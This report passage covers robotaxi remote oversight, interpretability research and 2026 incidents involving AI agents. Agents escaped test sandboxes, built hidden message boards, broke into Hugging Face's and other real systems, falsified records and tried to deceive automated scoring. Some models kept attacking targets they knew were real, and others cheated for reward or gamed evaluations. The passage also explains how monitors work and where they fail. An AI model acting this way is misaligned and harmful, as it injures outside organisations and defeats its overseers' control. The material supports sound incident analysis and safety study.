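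When a single car is uncertain, it is sensible for it to stop and wait for help, but hundreds of cars doing this at once can block the streets. The rule of stopping and waiting, which would have protected the pedestrian in the Cruise collision, would therefore have to be limited to dangerous events, such as a collision with a person, and those requests for help would have to be answered first.

### What companies told the Senate

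Senator Edward Markey wrote to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro to ask about their remote staff. According to School Bus Fleet, his 2026 report, *Remote Backseat Operators*, found that every company refused to disclose how often its staff intervene. The delay between cars and remote operators varied widely, and each company set its own limit for how long a delay was unsafe.

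Waymo was the only one of the companies that used staff overseas. It told Markey that about half of its 70 agents on duty were in the United States and half in the Philippines, and that it trained the overseas agents in US road laws. A substantial share of its agents had no US driving licence. Markey called using agents in the Philippines unacceptable. The Austin case does not support that criticism, because the agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan.

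The companies argue that remote staff advise the car but do not drive it. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Tesla described remote help as a safeguard used throughout the industry. It said its operators step in only for unusual situations, such as an unexpected road closure or an emergency scene, and that the vehicle remains responsible for driving. Thubron reports that Tesla also said guidance was more frequent at Waymo, but that claim deserves some caution because Waymo is a direct competitor.

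Delay is more dangerous when a person drives a car remotely than when they only advise it. A car moving at 25 mph covers about 5.6 metres in half a second, but a stationary car can wait that long for advice without harm, and its own sensors can still stop it if a child steps out. Delay can also make advice wrong. If a bus extends its stop arms after the camera takes the picture an agent is looking at, the agent's answer of "No" may match the picture but be out of date.

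The distinction also does not settle who makes the decision. The agent in Michigan did not steer or accelerate, but the car stayed still until the agent answered and then drove past the bus. Patriot operators had to judge a computer's classification with little independent evidence, and a remote agent who sees only what a car transmits may be in a similar position. The companies' argument would be stronger if they could show that their software checks an agent's answer against the car's sensors before acting on it.

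This is difficult to assess from outside without the missing intervention rates. If a company's agents answered 10,000 questions a day and got one in 1,000 wrong, its cars would receive ten wrong answers a day. To judge whether any of those answers led to harm, outsiders would also need the company to report what the cars did next.

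## Complete internal records: a microprocessor and neural networks

Robotaxi companies hold records that outsiders cannot check, but researchers who study a simulated computer chip or an artificial neural network can read every internal signal without error and rerun the system as often as they like. Such a system is trivially observable in the control theory sense, because its full state is on record. These systems therefore show how well people can understand a machine when they have complete data.

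### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in early computers such as the Apple I, as if it were a brain. Engineers had already photographed the chip and mapped the connections of its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. A simulator based on this map reproduced the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording ran the opening seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as an animal behaviour.

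Jonas and Kording chose a chip because electrical engineering students learn how one works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small internal stores). The arithmetic unit that does the addition is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to this description.

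One method was to damage the chip and see what stopped working, as neuroscientists do with lesions in the brain. The researchers disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while 1,560 others were each necessary for all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

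A single game can depend on a transistor whose function is not specific to that game. Suppose a transistor helps carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, which it would do in any program. A game that adds 15 and 1 while starting up needs this transistor, because 1111 + 1 = 10000 in binary. A game that adds only smaller numbers may start without it. If the first game is Donkey Kong, the lesion correctly shows that the game depends on the transistor, but someone who knew nothing about processors might wrongly conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

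The other methods also found real patterns that said little about how the chip works.

| Method | What it returned | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves, which relate a transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses | None of the five that the researchers displayed was directly related to brightness; the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game |
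| Correlations among 64 transistors | Most pairs were almost unrelated, but the group as a whole was strongly coordinated | Brain recordings show a similar pattern, so it does not distinguish a simple mechanism from a complex one |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that differed between regions, much like brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results | In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
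| Dimensionality reduction, which summarises all the transistors with a few shared patterns | Some of the six patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing | The signals are real, but they do not explain how the chip carries out instructions |

Dimensionality reduction came closest to recovering the chip's actual design. But the researchers identified the patterns it found by comparing them with a list of 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Neuroscientists have no such list for the brain. Without the list, the researchers would have seen a regular pulse and had to guess whether it coordinated the chip or was a side effect.

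### Replies to the microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording applied these methods without a hypothesis about what the chip contained. A fair objection is that this approach was unlikely to reveal much, and they partly agree. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one, and they could have learned more from lesions by controlling which code the chip was running. For instance, a broken adder would have been much easier to recognise with a program that only did addition. But they doubt that hypotheses alone would be enough for the brain, because the number of possible models is enormous and existing data rule out few of them.

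A chip is also a poor stand-in for a brain. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and can sometimes take over from damaged neighbours. Jonas and Kording accept that this limits what their results can show about brains, but most of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one physical type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a more serious difference, which is that nobody knows whether the brain can be summarised as a hierarchy of modules. If it can't, a method's failure to recover the chip's hierarchy is weaker evidence that the method is unsuitable for brains.

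Better methods might succeed where these failed. Jonas and Kording suggest searching explicitly for hierarchical structure or combining data from several processors, and they propose testing such methods on the chip. Their study is therefore evidence against particular ways of analysing a complete record, but it doesn't show that such a record can't be understood. It also doesn't measure understanding numerically, so its conclusion rests on the researchers' judgement, which anyone can check against a textbook.

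### From activations to candidate concepts

Developers can read and change every number inside a language model. These numbers include its weights, which are set during training, and its activations, which it computes from those weights and a particular text. Birardi and Paulo note in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that the exact computations are known but still very hard to interpret. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain these computations.

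Unlike the chip, a neural network has no designer's diagram to check an explanation against. Its units, called neurons, are also hard to interpret individually, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers think this is partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

Suppose a model has only two neurons but uses three concepts. Concept A raises the first neuron by 1, concept B raises the second by 1, and concept C raises both by 1. If both neurons read 1, even someone with a complete record of them cannot tell whether the text contains C or both A and B.

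A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that proposes an answer. It describes the model's activations x as a sum of features, which are candidate concepts:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the pattern of neuron activity for the first feature, and f₁ is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the features to make the sum as accurate as possible while keeping most of them inactive. In the example, training would favor C over A and B together, because C needs only one active feature. Researchers then read the texts on which each feature is most active and label it, for example as "Texas". Favoring few active features is an assumption about how models work, so the result is a hypothesis about the model's concepts.

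Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built on this idea to trace how concepts influence one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of a model that process information at each position in a text. Substituting the transcoder for these parts produces a "replacement model" built from features. For any prompt, the researchers can then draw an attribution graph showing which features contributed to which others, and finally to the next word. Each direct contribution is

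contribution = strength of the source feature × weight of its connection to the target.

If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature. A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Removing the least influential parts typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth, but loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

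### How much the explanations cover

No single percentage describes how much of a model these methods explain. In a small 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next word or word fragment matched the original's in 50 percent of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only cases that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions.

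In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They reported "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, an estimate based on their own subjective judgment. Even in these successful cases, they said, their explanations captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose their published examples from the successes, so those examples alone give too favourable an impression of the method.

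Some gaps in the graphs are visible as "error nodes". Where the features fail to reproduce the original activations, an error node supplies the difference but has no interpretation. In one case, Claude refused to write malicious software although the user had disguised the request with odd capitals and scrambled letters. Almost every node for the disguised text was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. This is a serious weakness for anyone supervising a model, because people who want to misuse it have reason to write unusual prompts.

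Other gaps are harder to notice. A model moves information between positions in a text through a process called attention, but the graphs do not explain how attention selects that information. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally". It does not show that the model drew on "Sally" because that name had followed "Aunt" before. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War likewise did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

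### Testing an explanation by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer as the original through different computations. Researchers therefore test the graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph suggested that Claude had first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital, while also using a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

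The California replacement is a more demanding test than disabling transistors on the chip. Disabling a transistor shows that something depends on it, whereas the replacement tested whether the model would give a specific new answer predicted in advance. The result is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate representation of the state on this prompt.

The evidence for whole graphs is weaker. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original responded in fairly similar ways, but the differences grew considerably in later layers. The researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the layer where the effect was largest, which makes a positive result easier to get. Models can also compensate for damage, an effect called self-repair, so a component may matter even if disabling it changes nothing. Operators of the leaking hot-water tank faced the same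 difficulty when its controllers masked the leak.

An explanation that holds for one prompt may also fail on another. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined a task that interpretability researchers have studied for years, in which a model must identify the indirect object of a sentence. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper traced many varied prompts in three models and found no single mechanism for the task. The mechanism changed systematically with the structure of the prompt, so researchers may be able to describe a small number of variants.

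An explanation may also cover only a model's most likely answers. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model's network could reproduce the most probable outputs but not the full range. This matters for safety if the behaviour a supervisor is worried about is rare.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe a 2025 Anthropic experiment that tested whether investigators could find an objective deliberately hidden in a model. The researchers trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model then tended to do what it had learned reward models favour, even when this made its answers worse for users.

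Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke the behaviour. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

Access clearly helped, but four teams are too few to show how much. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show that they needed to read the model's internals. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the experiment as a good test of understanding. Like the microprocessor study, the experiment had a known correct answer, which most tests of explanations lack.

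*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test of methods, with 56 models in which researchers had implanted hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that performed well by themselves did not improve the agent's results, which suggests that the agent could not use their output well. A human expert might have done better with them. The method of implanting a behaviour also greatly affected how easily the agent found it, so success on these models may not carry over to objectives that arise by accident.

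Internal access can also reveal what ordinary tests miss. According to Google DeepMind's account, Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognising a test, then subtracted it from the activations during evaluation. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. This method, called steering, only partly suppressed the recognition and can have side effects. The 8 percent figure is therefore not a precise estimate of the model's behaviour in normal use, but it is good evidence that the original result of zero was misleading.

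The researchers did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate method, did not work better than the single pair of prompts. The researchers knew what they were looking for, which Jonas and Kording had said would have helped in their own study of the chip.

### The dispute over full understanding

Researchers have used the Sonnet result in a dispute about what interpretability research should aim for. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts with practical problems, tries the simplest method first and judges progress by measurable results. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). When Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said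 Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

One reason was the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 making them more accurate without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. It had also predicted that detectors built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. When researchers already have a specific question, it recommends collecting relevant examples.

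Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. He compares practical methods to changing a program's settings until it works again. Such a repair may later fail without warning, but someone who understands the cause of the fault can better predict when the repair will keep working. He thinks this matters because future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones.

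Gao's main evidence is that explanations have become simpler. A 2022 account of the indirect-object task involved more than two dozen attention heads, the units that move information between positions, with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and says a person can often fully understand the result in a day. But the team got these results by training new models with very few connections, so the results don't yet show that anyone can explain an existing commercial model this way. Gao also acknowledges that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of explanation that researchers have devised.

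A commenter on Gao's essay argues that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Working on one question at a time does not remove the problem, because a complete answer would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could make that answer wrong. Gao responds to such doubts that the goal may be impossible but would be valuable enough to justify the attempt.

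The practical approach has critics too. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who must compete with simpler methods on practical tasks will stop producing understanding. It also warns that tools which describe activations in ordinary language may describe reasoning that never took place. A fluent but false description would be worse than an unreadable record, because a supervisor could mistake it for an observation.

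The dispute is hard to settle partly because the field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research directions, each with its own trade-offs. They ask whether understanding models makes them safer, and list false confidence from a partial or incorrect explanation as a risk.

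A supervisor may need only a partial explanation to find one harmful objective, as the Anthropic experiment showed. Showing that a model has no harmful objective is much harder, because one could lie in the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. The commenter's objection applies fully to this second task, which none of the methods tested so far can accomplish.

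## AI agents in 2026: incidents found in the records afterwards

A language model's activations are hard to interpret, but a model working as an agent also leaves a record in ordinary language. This transcript contains the agent's tool calls, their results and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In their transcripts, the agents described what they were doing and acknowledged that it was outside their task. OpenAI's staff had noticed several warning signs in the weeks before, but they did not connect the break-in with their own test until a week after it ended.

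### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI describes the test in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

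Some of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 tasks, or 22 percent, that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents had built the board on an internal server that OpenAI intended only for supplying software packages, and they also found ways to reach the internet through this server. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

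Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents had used the board. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that the agents had quickly worked out which answers to submit. But the agents expected a program to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running such a check.

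The two reports explain the attack differently, although both rely on the agents' transcripts. OpenAI describes the agents as searching for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution, which fits the second explanation better.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

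OpenAI's report makes it possible to separate the signals that reached its staff from what they made of them.

| Date | Signal | Interpretation at the time | Who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI does not say | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security alert about a port sweep, which is a search of a network for open connections | An ExploitGym run was using the package server as a message board and a way into the network, but did not need to stop | Responders and on-call staff |
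| 5 July | An alert after the package server failed | Somebody had gained administrator rights over the server, so it needed rebuilding | Incident responders |
| 7 July | No new alert | Apparently, that the repairs were sufficient to resume testing | OpenAI does not name who approved the restart |
| 19 July | A security alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | Models in an ExploitGym run were behaving unexpectedly; nothing suggested a link to Hugging Face | Responders |
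| 20 July | Login credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced after its break-in | The two companies were probably investigating the same incident | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

The internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, when the board was about two weeks old. OpenAI does not say what the team concluded or whom it told. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats the team's observation as something the whole company knew, which OpenAI's report does not establish. OpenAI wrote that some earlier signals "could have triggered an earlier response", not that they could have prevented the break-in.

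By 27 June the responders had traced the alert to ExploitGym and knew that agents were exchanging messages. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator rights over the server on 26 June, since OpenAI first mentions responders finding evidence of this on 5 July.

OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A test of hacking ability is likely to set off security alerts, so this alert may have looked normal, as the hot drain pipe did at Three Mile Island. The advice may also look worse in hindsight than it was, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. But a hacking test could not explain the message board. Each agent was supposed to be working alone, so the messages were evidence that the isolation had failed.

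The agents' heavy use of the package server made it unavailable late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised account and other signs of the takeover. They took the server offline, replaced it and blocked the weaknesses the agents had used. Yet according to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Other staff had identified the board eight days earlier. By Endsley's standard for teams, awareness fell short because these leaders lacked a fact they needed for their own duties.

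The repairs fixed the server but didn't address the agents' reasons for attacking it. They seemed to work at first, as three attempts to reach outside websites through the new server failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC. By the end of 8 July, the agents had a new message board.

OpenAI wrote in a later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later saw the cause as models using misaligned strategies, which their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. The repairs in early July are consistent with the first view. An engineer who sees a weakness in a server will fix it, but has reason to stop the test after seeing agents persistently look for weaknesses.

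OpenAI lists no alerts between the restart and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, although OpenAI's stored transcripts already contained detailed evidence of who was responsible.

On 19 July agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported, these included sensor credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

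Responders discovered the connection to Hugging Face only after they found some of its credentials in an outside account where the agents had stored files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker by comparing their records.

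This account of what the staff knew comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research could not check it because they had agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or its response. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article on earlier warnings. Two employees reportedly emailed executives months beforehand to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible. The newspaper had seen messages, but its account of what followed relies on unnamed employees. If that account is accurate, a failure to understand the data explains only part of what happened, because executives had also accepted a known weakness in the company's monitoring of its tests.

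### Reading the records afterwards

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their understanding changed substantially each time because they received more data.

| Visit | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Too much uncertainty about missing data for confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | The same 285, which covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity | An outline of the kinds of messages, but not of how well the agents had coordinated |
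| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | A history of the agents' large joint projects |

The investigators also had a copy of the message board. Its 1.2 million entries contained more than 70,000 separate messages and files, many of which the agents had split into pieces. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They traced 93 to an exact action and six to a likely agent, but could not trace the remaining one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also falsified some of the records, and OpenAI and METR describe the extent differently.

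The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to look up the date or received a dated reply from a website. Their estimates were usually accurate to within a minute, but in one test the error was about nine hours. Accurate timing matters in an incident where the order of events helps to show which agent influenced another.

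The investigators also misread data that was complete. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often on the board, and they first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name. That agent had started the main board, and a second agent with a similar name had given hundreds of assignments to others.

Reading every transcript would have been impractical, even for a group of people. Many ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If the average was two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain about 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all.

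The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that one analysis agent left out a large amount of data when drawing an early chart, and that another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these errors, and they expect that others remain.

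Bias may be a more serious problem than isolated mistakes. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had written an innocent-looking description of a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, although they saw no specific sign of it.

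The investigators had the model search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, but even the summaries were too long, and they did not have time to read much of the analysis from some of the searches. They think a competent person with enough time would have made fewer errors, but that they could not have done the investigation in six days without AI.

The findings vary in reliability. The existence of the board and the approximate number of agents are well supported, because the investigators could compare messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. The investigators are less certain about the agents' motives and how well they coordinated, since both depend on the AI's reading of long passages. The weakest findings are about what did not happen. For example, the searches found little evidence of agents trying to deceive people rather than automated checks, but the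 AI tended to read charitably and could have missed a few important cases.

According to SMARTmania's Czech report *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help it examine its own log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face completed the work with GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

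### Anthropic's review of old test runs

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents. The earliest was in April.

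Anthropic began the review on 23 July and, knowing what to look for, had identified all three incidents by the next day. At one minute per run, a person would need about 2,350 hours to read all the transcripts, so software presumably did most of the searching. The evidence had been in the records unnoticed for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the activity either.

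The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and staff at both companies believed this too, but the connection was open. If they had been right, any company that Claude attacked would have been fictional, and nothing in the transcripts would have needed urgent attention.

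Claude's reasoning contained evidence against the belief that it was in a simulation. In all four runs that affected the same organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The model had written early on that publishing it would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three incidents in different tests are too few to show that newer models behave better.

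Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs during the tests or checking every possible internet connection beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Checking the connections would probably have been more dependable, because a simple test can detect a working connection, while someone reading the transcripts would have had to decide whether a realistic-looking company was real.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

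In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second AI model reads an agent's reasoning and actions and flags signs of trouble, such as deception or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI already did this before July, mainly for agents that wrote code for its own staff, but it monitored research tests such as ExploitGym much less. Its security tools alerted staff to unusual network and account activity, but the agents' written explanations of that activity went largely unread.

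Scores were a poor substitute for reading the transcripts. OpenAI later found that the models involved had cheated more often as their training progressed, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case an agent was rewarded for copying the answer it was supposed to work out, and anyone looking only at the score would have seen a solved task. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, describes this as a general problem. Companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once, so staff can watch scores rise without seeing how the models achieved them.

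OpenAI is extending monitoring to all work in which its models use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour. If the people who receive such an alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under this rule, staff would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue the 27 June run, which they let continue because they saw no need to stop it.

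OpenAI claimed in August that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it published no test of this claim at the time. By late October it had run one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company replayed the recorded activity with the new safeguards in place, and they produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

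The replay makes the claim more credible, but OpenAI ran it on an incident its engineers had already studied, as Uber did when it simulated the Tempe crash with new software. The timing also depends on what counts as an escape. Agents reached an outside website about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. An alert about 30 hours before the break-in would therefore have come well after the first sign that the isolation had failed.

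A case from September is better evidence because OpenAI did not know about it beforehand. During a training run, a model got past the network restrictions and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still in progress. But one success is not enough to estimate how many incidents the system misses, and OpenAI's August report gives no rates for missed incidents or false alarms.

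The false alarm rate matters because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a monitor had read Anthropic's 141,006 runs, caught all six harmful ones and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others. It would have produced 147 alerts, of which 141 were false. If each alert took 30 minutes to check, staff would have spent more than 70 hours on the false ones. With about 24 false alarms for every real one, they could have come to expect the next alert to be false too.

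OpenAI tries to reduce this burden by monitoring in layers. Detectors first look for suspicious patterns in a model's activations. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and further AI agents can read the whole transcript to decide whether a person needs to look at it. This saves people a great deal of reading, but it is open to the objection Woods and colleagues made to filtering software. Staff will see an unusual incident only if the earlier layers flag it as significant.

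The incidents of 2026 give some grounds for optimism about monitoring agents by reading their reasoning. OpenAI found that the agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scoring system. Wijk and colleagues searched for signs that agents had altered their chain of thought to fool the scorer and found none. They suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. If training penalised models for what they wrote in their reasoning, they might learn to leave out the incriminating parts without changing their behaviour.

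An agent's candid reasoning can mislead a monitor if the agent is wrong. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, and Wijk and colleagues found that AI reviewers tend to accept the viewpoint of the agent they are reading. A reviewer could therefore read Claude's explanation and conclude that no real company was at risk, although a record of network traffic would have contradicted that conclusion. Monitors that check an agent's reasoning against independent evidence are likely to be more reliable than those that read only the reasoning, as the Patriot shootdowns also suggest.

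### Outside access and legal action

OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine. It set the dates, and the seven questions, one of which it had added, needed its approval. It could also remove unpublished information from their report. The investigators took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They stand by their conclusions, but they say that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced how they drafted the report.

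Critics want outsiders to have more control. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, has called for a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. The Next Web pointed out that European rules require companies to report serious incidents only for models they have placed on the market. The model behind most of the attack was never released. In October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that AI companies had promised to admit outside evaluators but still had considerable control over what those evaluators could see and publish.

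Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees access to its systems comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data. This removes some of the restrictions that applied at OpenAI, but it doesn't solve the problem of volume. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, and compared the arrangement with that at large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners.

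SMARTmania reports that in June 2026, models in training at OpenAI gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites. One was looking for figures on spending on skin medicines. When it could not find them, it obtained non-public access to a statistics service and downloaded internal files and credentials. OpenAI apologised on 28 September and accepted that it should have told the authorities sooner. The list of affected institutions grew from four to five on 4 October.

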